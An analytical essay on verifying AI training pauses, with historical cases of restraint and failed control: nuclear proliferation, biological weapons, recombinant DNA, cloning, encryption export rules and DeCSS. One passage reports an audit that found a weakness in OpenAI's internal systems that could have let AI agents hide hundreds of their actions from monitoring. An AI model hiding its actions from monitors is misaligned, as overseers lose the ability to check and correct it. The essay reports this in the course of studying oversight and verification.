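A company or country that agrees to hold back needs to know whether the other side is doing the same. In the assurance game, verification reassures a company that wants to keep the agreement, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it has to deter one that wants to break it.

The first table can be used to work out how reliable inspections must be. If the chance of disaster is 10 per cent, a company that builds secretly while its rival holds back can expect to gain 7. If the rival finds out early enough to build as well, each can expect to lose 2. Cheating is therefore worthwhile unless the chance of being caught in time is above about 78 per cent. If both companies think AI is perfectly safe, that chance must be above 90 per cent to deter cheating, so inspections have to be more reliable when companies see less danger.

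The two sides would first have to agree on what holding back means. OpenAI's September pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model practises by trial and error, and the use of its frontier models inside the company. Anthropic's delay covers pretraining but not smaller experiments. A rival could honour either kind of pause and still make progress by the other route. Inspectors would therefore need evidence on several points:

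- how many advanced chips each side has, and where they are, so that nobody can train in an undeclared data centre
- what the chips in declared data centres are doing
- whether the developer is using its finished models to design their successors
- how much computing goes into experiments too small to count as a training run.

It is hard to tell whether chips are being used for training, because the same chips can also answer customers' questions. Inspectors can detect pretraining to some extent from the constant traffic between chips. But in reinforcement learning, much of the computing goes into running copies of the model on practice problems, which looks a lot like serving customers. Nuclear arms inspectors can count missiles without learning how to build them, but AI inspectors might have to examine records of the work itself, which contain the trade secrets a company most wants to keep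 from its rivals.

Inspectors based inside the companies could see much of this. Amodei wants them to have the same access as employees, and the Sanders–Casar bill would give regulators full access to companies' systems, staff and facilities. A pilot project at OpenAI suggests that inspectors would find problems. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, reviewed the company's internal systems and discovered several weaknesses, one of which could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). However, they were checking OpenAI's safeguards, and a rival would also want to know what OpenAI was training. The auditors under the White House accord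 will monitor safety too. No Chinese company has signed the accord, and the channel between Washington and Beijing is for reporting incidents, so neither side learns from them what the other is training.

The evidence also has to arrive quickly. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October, so a competitor that relied on its public statements would have learned of it three weeks late. A final training run can take as little as three months. Inspectors who visited twice a year could miss one, and by the time they found out, the side that had held back might be too far behind to respond.

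Inspectors would also have more places to watch each year. If the compute needed to train a given model falls by two-thirds each year, a training run that takes 10,000 chips now will take about 1,100 in two years and 370 in three, few enough to fit in a single room.

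## Technologies whose spread was limited

Nuclear weapons are the best-known example of a powerful technology that few countries possess, so people who doubt that AI must spread usually begin with them. For more than sixty years, international inspectors have checked whether governments keep their promises not to acquire these weapons.

### Forecasts that overshot

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy warned that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have them in the 1970s. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) counts only ten countries that have ever had them, including South Africa.

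Carl Robichaud, who co-leads a philanthropic programme on nuclear weapons, writes in the magazine Asterisk that Kennedy's warning drew on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. The study named eight countries that might acquire the bomb by 1973.

| Country on McNamara's list | What happened |
|---|---|
| China | Tested a bomb in 1964 |
| Israel | Secretly built one in 1967 |
| India | Tested a device in 1974 |
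| South Africa | Built six weapons, then dismantled them |
| Sweden, Australia | Seriously considered the bomb but never built one |
| Japan, West Germany | Never built one |

Half of these countries built a bomb, though only China and Israel did so within the predicted time. The study's larger error was predicting that many more countries would follow as the cost fell.

In the mid-1960s the CIA expected only one more country to acquire nuclear weapons in the next ten years. In 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device, and within a year the CIA listed ten candidates. Since then South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have acquired the bomb, and nine countries have it today. In *Predicting Proliferation*, Yusuf (2009) surveyed forecasts from the start of the Cold War onwards and found them persistently inaccurate, mostly because they were too pessimistic.

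One early forecast underestimated how quickly the bomb would spread. In 1949 an American intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb and 1950 as the earliest possible one. The Soviet Union tested its bomb a few months later. Analysts had underestimated how determined Stalin was to get it. Later analysts assumed too readily that countries able to build a bomb would do so. Canada had taken part in the wartime project and ran its own reactors, but had declined to build atomic weapons since 1945. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, nonetheless wrote in 1960 that no country physically able to make them had yet resisted the temptation.

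Kennedy was trying to prevent the spread he predicted, so forecasting error does not explain the whole gap between 25 and nine. Time's *Week of Mar. 29, 1963* quotes him as fearing ten nuclear powers by 1970 "unless we are successful". If warnings like his led governments to act, they helped keep the number below the forecast, though nobody can say by how much.

### Why most countries stayed out

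Robichaud thinks that most governments weighed the costs and benefits of the bomb and decided against it. He names four influences on that decision.

The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that did without nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed its own allies' nuclear ambitions. Exporters also made a bomb harder to build after India's 1974 test, which used plutonium made in a reactor supplied by Canada. The main suppliers agreed to sell certain equipment only to buyers who accepted inspections.

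Governments that sought nuclear weapons anyway came under pressure. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United Nations authorised sanctions against Iraq, Iran and North Korea. In the 1970s, the United States also pressed its ally South Korea to cancel the purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium, and pressed Taiwan, another ally, to stop similar work.

The fourth influence, which Robichaud thinks may matter most, is a norm against acquiring the bomb. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and those that had tested them agreed not to share the technology and to negotiate towards disarmament. Robichaud compares the early treaty to "a white picket fence", since France, China and several countries with active weapons programmes stayed outside it. The treaty now has 191 signatories.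 All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean have joined a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons from their region. Such a treaty gives each country the reassurance that players in an assurance game need, that its neighbours are holding back too.

It is hard to tell how much each influence contributed. Sweden gave up its programme in the 1960s although it belonged to no alliance, so promises of protection can't explain every case. But the norm didn't stop Israel, Pakistan and South Africa from building nuclear weapons, and all three had hostile neighbours and no superpower they trusted to fight for them. The norm seems to work best on countries that already feel fairly safe. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine handed over the Soviet weapons left on their territory in return for economic and security assistance, and Russia's later invasion of Ukraine has made that look like a bad deal.

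### The bottleneck

These influences would have mattered much less if fissile material had been easy to get. Only 0.7 per cent of the atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, the useful kind, and bomb makers want about 90 per cent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out inspections under the treaty, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb. Extracting that much takes about six tonnes of natural uranium and thousands of early-model centrifuges running for about a year. Plutonium has to be made in a reactor and separated from highly radioactive spent fuel. Both routes need large, unusual plants that inspectors can monitor.

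A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and the treaty allows peaceful enrichment. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to about 4 per cent. Reaching that level takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach the 90 per cent used in bombs, because it removes most of the unwanted atoms. A country can therefore come close to a weapon without breaking the treaty.

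Inspectors also depended on what governments chose to declare. In the 1990s they discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had run a covert weapons programme. The IAEA responded with an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more access, but it applies only in the 140 or so countries that have accepted it. Robichaud believes a careful, patient cheat would probably still succeed.

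### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got round the export controls on a large scale. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch firm that helped develop centrifuges for Urenco, a European enrichment company. He went home in 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers, and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. From the late 1980s he and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, which also received a bomb design. They divided the orders among workshops and middlemen in several countries, so many of the people making the parts didn't need to know what they were for. One factory was in Malaysia, and traders in Dubai forwarded the goods.

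In October 2003 Western governments diverted a ship that was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and two months later Libya renounced its weapons programme. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day.

The network operated for about fifteen years before governments shut it down, so the controls clearly had gaps. But its customers still had much to do before they could build a weapon. Libya had parts and a design but too few people skilled enough to use them, and it never ran a working enrichment plant. North Korea made its first bombs with plutonium from its own reactor. Iran gained the most, because it based its first large enrichment plant on Khan's design, but it has not tested a weapon.

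### More warheads and a treaty under strain

The treaty did far less to restrain countries that already had the bomb. When the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union had 57,000 nuclear weapons between them, by Robichaud's count. The world total had fallen to about 12,187 by January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the latest yearbook from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace institute.

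That decline may soon end. The total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*). The number available for use rose by about 130 in a year, to 9,745, although part of the increase comes from a new assessment of Russia's forces. All nine nuclear-armed countries are modernising their arsenals, and China's, at about 620 warheads, is growing fastest. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

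Limits on testing may have kept nuclear bombs from becoming more powerful. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* notes that the largest nuclear explosion took place in 1961, and suggests that test bans helped prevent a larger one. Another likely reason is that missiles became more accurate, so armed forces had little use for bigger warheads.

Even the limit on new nuclear states looks less secure than it did. On 12 November 2026 Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the country's supreme leader, asked the authorities to study leaving the NPT. Until then the idea had circulated mainly in parliament, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026). TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* reports that bills are already drafted and that parliament would act as soon as the state decided to leave. Iran remains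 a member and officially says it does not want the bomb. Robichaud counts military pressure among the reasons for restraint, but in Iran, where American and Israeli strikes killed the previous supreme leader in February, it has also strengthened the argument for a deterrent. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

### Luck and cost

Suleyman denies that nuclear weapons have ever been truly contained. He points to the thousands of warheads still deployed, the new states that want them and a long list of accidents and close calls, from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to the disappearance of nuclear materials from an American government employee's car in 2017. In *The Coming Wave* he adds that the weapons are extremely complex and expensive to develop. On this view, luck and cost explain much of the limited spread that might be credited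 to diplomacy.

Luck has affected whether nuclear weapons are used more than how far they spread. A false alarm that almost starts a war does not explain why Japan has no bomb. But luck does make the record less reassuring, because nine nuclear states are more than enough to cause a catastrophe.

Cost limited the number of countries that could build nuclear weapons, but it does not predict which of them did. Pakistan and North Korea built them despite being poor, while Germany and Japan could easily have afforded them but did not build them. Some of the cost also comes from restraint, since export controls and sanctions make every programme slower and more expensive.

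### Biological weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war but allowed countries to make and store them. After the Second World War, both superpowers had large biological weapons programmes. President Nixon ended the American one in November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers saw little military value in biological weapons for a country with nuclear weapons. They also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

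The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and nearly every country has joined. But it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Governments spent years negotiating a system of inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would miss determined cheats and might expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. Inspections would have been difficult anyway, because the equipment that grows bacteria for weapons can also make vaccines.

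The Soviet Union broke the convention from the start. Soon after signing in 1972, it set up Biopreparat, a network of apparently civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, smallpox and plague. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed.

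AI Impacts considers the taboo against biological weapons one of the strongest there is, and no country openly has a programme today. But the Soviet case shows that a lack of open programmes is poor evidence that countries are complying with a treaty if nobody can check.

Few biological weapons programmes produced weapons an army could rely on. Germs die in storage and in sunlight, and an attacker has to spread them in a form that people will inhale. The effects take days to appear, depend on the weather and may reach the attacker's own side.

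Tacit knowledge was another obstacle. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former weapons scientists, describes a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan that was meant to produce an anthrax weapon already developed elsewhere in the Soviet Union. The plant had the documents and some experienced staff, but still took years. Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult with trained scientists among its members, tried to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s but caused no known deaths. It then turned to nerve gas and killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

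The convention therefore only partly explains why germ weapons are rare. Technical difficulties explain much of the rest, and better tools could reduce them.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

Geneticists once stopped some of their own experiments before anyone had been harmed. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them feared that a modified microbe might escape and give people cancer. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments until they understood the risks. Vermeer quotes Berg's later claim that university and industrial laboratories universally observed the moratorium, though Berg was not a neutral witness.

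In February 1975 about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at Asilomar in California and agreed that recombinant DNA research should resume under restrictions. Experiments judged riskier required more secure laboratories and bacteria so weakened that they could hardly survive outside, and the most dangerous experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into guidelines, which it could enforce by withdrawing grants. It relaxed them over the following years as experience grew and the feared accidents did not happen. By 1978 scientists had used recombinant DNA to make human insulin in bacteria.

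The pause lasted about seven months and covered only a few kinds of experiment. The scientists who stopped gave up very little, because they expected to start again soon under rules they would help to write. The agreement also failed to restrain the Soviet government, which was the one most intent on misusing the science. Five Soviet scientists came to Asilomar and joined the consensus while their government was building up Biopreparat, which went on to use genetic engineering in its weapons research.

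### Cloned and edited babies

Nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned human baby. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned the cloning of people. But the United States never passed a federal ban, and the United Nations declaration is not binding, so the law can't be the whole explanation. Dolly was the only lamb to result from 277 reconstructed eggs, and hardly any doctor would accept such odds with a child. Most people who struggle to conceive also have other treatments. Related research continued. An American team made cloned human embryos in 2013 to obtain stem cells, and a Chinese team announced the birth of cloned monkeys in 2018. The restraint on human cloning has lasted, but demand for cloned children has never been strong.

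Editing an embryo's genes has a more obvious appeal, because it might spare a child an inherited disease. By 2013 scientists had developed CRISPR, a tool that made such edits far easier and more precise, and many of them soon called for a moratorium on using it to make babies. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. Most scientists in his field thought this was wrong, but one laboratory was enough, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. Vermeer adds that other researchers knew about the work and did not stop it.

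He had broken Chinese regulations, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. Some scientists elsewhere called for a worldwide moratorium on all clinical use, while others thought this unnecessary and unhelpful. Reports from the national science academies in 2020 and the World Health Organization in 2021 set out conditions for any future trials but did not strictly recommend one.

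Vermeer calls the affair a failure of governance, but the practice does not appear to have spread far. Three edited children are known, and no other scientist has publicly claimed to have made one. Demand has been limited here too, because most couples who carry a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. That may be changing. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive announced it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe.

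### Holding back when the gains were large

Cloning is an easy case because demand for it is weak. Jeffrey Heninger, a colleague of Katja Grace, looked for harder cases, in which somebody had a strong incentive to use a technology but still hesitated. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) summarises three of his case studies.

| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held it back | What went ahead |
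|---|---|---|---|
| Human challenge trials for covid vaccines | More than a month's delay, costing many thousands of lives | Medical ethics, enforced by review boards | Covid trials after several vaccines already had approval |
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year, for an outlay of $1–10 billion | Climate scientists and activists | Mostly studies on paper and computer |
| Nuclear power | In some countries, tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year | National bans and costly safety rules | Nuclear plants in many countries, with far more support in France than in Italy |

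Challenge trials test vaccines much faster than ordinary trials because researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. Scientists ran at least 60 challenge trials worldwide between 1970 and 2018, so they were rare but not forbidden. Korzekwa doubts that a company like Pfizer could have survived infecting volunteers in defiance of regulators and medical opinion. He also observes that regulators are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good. Officials therefore take less personal risk by delaying a useful vaccine than by allowing a dangerous trial.

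The geoengineering in the table would cool the planet by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The taboo on studying it was informal and depended on a few respected people. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, an influential climate scientist, published a paper on the subject, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Opposition to outdoor experiments lasted longer. Harvard researchers abandoned a small experiment in 2024 after years of protest, but in 2025 a British government agency agreed to fund outdoor tests and a private company, Stardust, raised $60 million.

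Restraint can reinforce itself by stopping people from learning whether a technology is safe or how to improve it. Critics of geoengineering object that nobody has shown it to be safe, but nobody can show this without the experiments they oppose. Nuclear plants became cheaper with experience until about 1970. Regulation and public opposition then reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to find cheaper and safer ways of building them, and costs rose. In 1973 the American government expected nuclear power to supply 55.8 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000, but it has supplied about 20 per cent since the late 1980s.

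AI Impacts makes the American case sound more dramatic than it was by imagining how surprised someone in 1978 would be to learn that no new nuclear plants would be built until 2023. According to its footnote, those dates run from the start of work on one plant to the completion of another. Dozens of American reactors begun before 1978 opened in the 1980s. High interest rates, slower growth in electricity demand and, later, cheap gas also discouraged new plants, so safety rules do not explain the whole decline.

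Korzekwa's own main doubt is about who stood to gain. If a power company replaces coal with nuclear energy, everyone nearby breathes cleaner air, but the company cannot charge them for it. A vaccine maker that finishes two months early might save thousands of lives but earn little more. The incentive for any one company or government may therefore have been closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion. Korzekwa expects AI developers to keep a larger share of the value they create than nuclear companies could. If he is right, they will find it harder to hold back than the sums in these cases suggest.

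In the AI Impacts essay, Heninger uses these cases to answer a common objection to restraint, that a long ban on advanced AI would require a global police state. He says that review boards, safety regulators and professional disapproval held these technologies back for decades while the rest of the economy kept growing. He argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that if regulation destroys such a cluster, it usually does not re-form in another country. Copying an existing technology is easier than developing a new one, so he concludes that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than it can prevent proliferation.

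By that reasoning, governments would have a better chance of stopping companies from training more capable models than of controlling those already published. But most of Heninger's examples of a worldwide pause lasted about 50 years, and he admits that they are much less informative about a ban meant to last 1,000. He thinks such a ban would survive only if each generation persuaded the next that it was worth keeping.

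## Controls that failed, and what separates the two groups

Governments have also tried and failed to contain some technologies. People often compare AI with one of these, encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For about 25 years the American government tried to restrict access to strong encryption, but the software was easy to copy and more and more people needed it.

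### How encryption got away

After the Second World War nearly all cryptography was military, and American law classed it as a munition. An exporter needed a State Department licence for each sale and had to name the customer. The department took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and so preferred foreign codes to be weak. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, point out that the law did not require officials to consider whether a ban would work, so they could block a sale even if the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere. Diffie and Landau both worked for a computer company that stood to gain from easier exports, but Vermeer gives much the same account.

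The near-monopoly ended in the 1970s. IBM developed a cipher that the government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, for sensitive but unclassified information. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman devised public-key cryptography, in work that van Oorschot's *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society* dates to 1975 and 1976. Until then, two people had to share a secret key before exchanging coded messages, but the new method let strangers create one over a line that anyone could tap.

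In a toy version, Ann and Ben openly agree on the numbers 3 and 17. Ann secretly picks 6, raises 3 to the 6th power (729), divides by 17 and sends Ben the remainder, 15. Ben secretly picks 7, does the same with 3 to the 7th power (2,187) and sends Ann the remainder, 11. Ann then raises 11 to the 6th power, and Ben raises 15 to the 7th. Both divide by 17 and get a remainder of 8, which is their key. An eavesdropper has seen 3, 17, 15 and 11, but still needs one of the secret numbers to work out the key. Finding one is easy with numbers this small, but infeasible when they are hundreds of digits long.

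The NSA tried to stop such ideas from spreading. It asked the National Science Foundation to stop funding cryptography research, without success. An NSA employee unofficially warned an engineers' institute that a talk by Hellman's group at Stanford could break the export laws, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The researchers consulted the university's lawyers and gave the talk anyway. The agency then hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on publication, but the committee proposed only that researchers send their papers to the NSA voluntarily. Diffie and Landau call the attempt to control research a dramatic failure, while Vermeer counts it as a success because officials and academics agreed on how far security reviews should go. Researchers cooperated for a time, but the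 NSA had no power to stop anyone who refused.

Export licences worked much better. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making a second version with stronger encryption for the home market would have cost extra and shown foreign customers that theirs was weaker. Many companies therefore sold weak encryption to everybody, so export rules also limited what Americans could buy.

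In 1992 the government agreed to approve products quickly if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a personal computer of the time could try them all in a month or so. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same computer would have needed about 5,500 years for the 56-bit keys of the Data Encryption Standard, and far longer than the age of the universe for a 128-bit key. Even 40 bits was a concession by the NSA, because an interception system has to select which messages to record within a fraction of a second, which it can't do if a large share of the world's traffic is encrypted.

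The limit applied to companies that asked for permission. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, wrote a free program for scrambling email called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), with keys far longer than the rules allowed. Someone posted it on the internet in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for more than a year, then dropped the case without explanation. Diffie and Landau suspect that one factor was a book from MIT Press containing PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. The government would have had to argue in court that it could stop an American publisher from exporting a book.

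In 1993 the US government introduced the Clipper chip, which offered strong encryption for telephones and other devices. It used 80-bit keys, but officials would hold a copy of each key so that police and intelligence agencies could listen in. Buyers were free to choose something else, and nearly all of them did. Foreign companies had even less reason than American ones to buy a telephone that US agencies could tap.

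From 1996 the government offered exporters easier terms if they built in ways to recover users' keys. That year a federal judge in California ruled that source code is speech, which put the legal basis of the controls in doubt. In 1998 campaigners built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) reported that production was spreading to more countries. Its survey counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, according to *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016).

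According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the government relaxed the rules on 56-bit products in 1998 and announced in September 1999 that it would allow exports with keys of any length after a technical review. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revised U.S. Encryption Export Control Regulations* (2000) put this into effect the following January. The government still required reviews before sale, reports afterwards, and licences for strong encryption going to foreign governments and armed forces, according to the Bureau's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001).

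| What the government tried to control | How | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Research, in the 1970s | Warnings, pressure on funding, voluntary review | The ideas were short, public and probably protected by free-speech law |
| Commercial products, until 2000 | Export licences and limits on key length | Customers needed better security, and foreign firms could supply it |
| Free software, from 1991 | A criminal investigation | Copies were already abroad, and the code could go into a book |
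| Encryption with a key for officials, from 1993 | The Clipper chip, then easier licences | Hardly anybody wanted it |

The controls did slow the spread of encryption among ordinary users. But according to Vermeer, motivated users, who probably worried the security agencies most, could still get it. He also describes damage that outlasted the policy. Engineers had built weak "export-grade" options into widely used standards, and in 2015, 15 years after the rules changed, researchers found that attackers could trick some web browsers and servers into using those options.

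### A program that courts could ban but not remove

The film industry had a similar problem with a much smaller program. Studios scrambled the films on DVDs, and each licensed player contained a key to unscramble them. The keys were 40 bits long, apparently because of the American export limit. In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, published DeCSS, a program that let people copy DVDs and helped others write players for computers that had no licensed one. He and two anonymous collaborators had written it after finding a key that one maker of player software had failed to hide. The studios could leave the exposed key off new discs, but they couldn't change the discs people already owned, and the cipher was so weak that programmers soon worked out many of the other keys.

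The studios sued in New York and won. In 2000 a judge forbade the hacker magazine *2600* to publish DeCSS or link to it, and an appeals court upheld the order the next year. The appeals court accepted that computer code is speech, but held that the law could still restrict what the code did. Opponents of the ban printed the program on T-shirts, turned it into a poem and encoded it as a very large prime number. In a separate case in California, an appeals court lifted an order against publication in 2004 because the supposed trade secret was by then all over the internet.

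The New York ruling still mattered to businesses. 321 Studios, which sold DVD-copying software in shops, closed in 2004 after losing in court. Courts could stop an American company from selling such a program, but anyone who searched for a free one could find it.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them by the thousand. After the Tokugawa family took control in 1603, its government supervised the main gunmaking towns, restricted who could order weapons, and bought fewer and fewer guns. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made the story famous, presenting Japan as an advanced country that had deliberately gone back to the sword. *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, lists the case among historical examples of restraint as a "250-year" ban.

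Specialists on Japan doubt much of this. In a 2009 article, the historian David Howell describes a countryside full of guns, which farmers used against wild boar and deer. Local lords also kept guns in their armouries. The government licensed and counted firearms but never abolished them. Armies had little reason to improve their guns, because Japan fought no major war for more than two centuries after the Shimabara rebellion of 1637–38. Only large-scale military use and development lapsed, and peace probably explains this at least as well as the rules or the samurai's attachment to swords.

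Japan's limits on guns lasted while one government dominated the country and no foreign power threatened it. American warships arrived in 1853 to demand that the country open its ports. The government and its domestic rivals then hurried to buy modern rifles, and by 1868 they were fighting a civil war with them.

### Comparing the cases

The table sets these failures and partial successes beside cases in which limits mostly held, and adds two parts of AI.

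| Case | Physical bottleneck | Capable actors | Detection | Everyday use | Visible harm | Substitutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Fissile material | Dozens of states | Fairly easy | None | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Allies' protection | Nine states have them |
| CFCs | Chemical plants | Few large producers | Easy, from the air | High | Ozone hole | Good ones | Nearly gone |
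| Biological weapons | Weak | Many states | Hard | None | Rare attacks | Other weapons | Rare, with secret cheating |
| Cloned babies | Eggs and clinics | Few laboratories | Moderate | Low | Failed animal pregnancies | Other fertility treatment | None known |
| Tokugawa guns | Gunmaking towns | One dominant government | Moderate | Some, on farms | Recent civil wars | Swords and bows | Limited until the 1850s |
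| Encryption | None | Hundreds of firms | Hard | High | Little | Foreign products | Controls failed |
| DeCSS | None | Anyone with a copy | Easy on public sites | Moderate | Mostly to studios | Licensed players | Ban failed |
| Training frontier AI | Advanced chips | A few companies | Easy for large sites | High | Limited so far | Existing models | Undecided |
| Published weights | Hardware, for large models | Anyone with a copy | Hard on private machines | High | Limited so far | Hosted models | Cannot be recalled |

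No single feature separates the successes from the failures. CFCs were as useful as encryption, but governments could detect them and industry could replace them. Biological weapons are hard to detect and need no rare material, yet few governments have wanted them. In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) argues that the bans on chemical and biological weapons were easier to agree on because some powerful countries thought they already had more effective weapons. This made monitoring less essential, because a country that cheated would gain less.

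Anyone with a copy of encryption software or DeCSS could make another at almost no cost, and plenty of ordinary people had a use for it. None of the successful controls applied to something with both features. If either is missing, a government can control a scarce input or rely on most people not wanting the thing.

The pattern is only suggestive. Six features, each marked present or absent, allow 64 combinations, and the table has only seven historical cases. Some of the entries are also matters of judgement. For example, a samurai and a farmer protecting his rice from boar would disagree about whether a gun counts as everyday equipment.

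### RAND's comparison

Vermeer offers a check, because he chose different cases and features. His table covers nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing | Yes | Decreasing | No | No |
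| Physical assets to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Encryption is the only one of the four without physical assets that a government could control, and the only one whose governance he treats as a cautionary tale. This fits the first condition above. Genetic engineering had low barriers too, but laboratories had to handle cells and human subjects under existing rules. We can learn little about restraint from the Internet, because the American government paid for its early development and then deliberately handed it to private organisations.

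His explanation of the encryption case is partly different, though, because it emphasises agreement on norms. He thinks the controls worked early on because academics accepted that the government had legitimate security concerns, and failed when that agreement broke down, partly because officials shut companies out of decisions. Cryptography had no physical bottleneck in 1980 either, so the missing bottleneck can't explain the timing by itself. Everyday usefulness can explain much of it. Few businesses needed encryption in 1980, but banks, hospitals and online shops did by the mid-1990s, so an agreement that had barely affected companies now interfered with their business.

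Vermeer classes genetic engineering as having no military use, but notes that this describes policy at the time of the Asilomar conference. The Soviet Union was already planning to use genetic engineering in weapons. A 1975 table would therefore have been wrong about the feature that mattered most to Soviet decisions, and a 2026 table about AI could contain a similar mistake.

### Frontier training and the bomb

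In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept the central likeness between AI and nuclear weapons. Both need a finite physical input, and few actors have much of it. They estimated that the United States and China held more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI.

They think the differences matter more. A country can run a nuclear power station on imported fuel without enriching uranium or extracting plutonium itself, so a treaty can allow the power station and forbid the other two activities. AI has no such dividing line, because a model that helps a chemist find a drug may also help somebody make a nerve agent. Governments also have less direct control over AI. In 2023 companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two, whereas only states have ever built nuclear weapons.

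Klyman and Piliero would therefore put more effort into limiting what countries do with AI. One of their precedents is a 1972 agreement under which the American and Soviet navies stopped some dangerous manoeuvres but kept their ships. Such a rule could still work after a technology spreads, but it depends on knowing who broke it, and it doesn't bind criminals.

The computing bottleneck is also less permanent than the nuclear one. The amount of uranium-235 a bomb needs depends on physics and has changed little in decades, but the amount of computing needed to train a given model keeps falling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore proposes a treaty that would restrict research into better training methods as well as chips. Such a treaty would have to control ideas, which were the first thing the NSA failed to control.

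*The Closing Window* (2026) describes a similar plan. Governments would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and limit how much computing anyone could use for training. People could keep using existing models, which the paper considers not catastrophically dangerous. If somebody did create a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors would also have to monitor every cluster able to run it, including small ones. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) likewise argues that once dangerous models exist, limits on training matter less and governments have to control how those models are used. Frontier training therefore resembles the nuclear case only until somebody finishes a dangerous model and loses control of the file.

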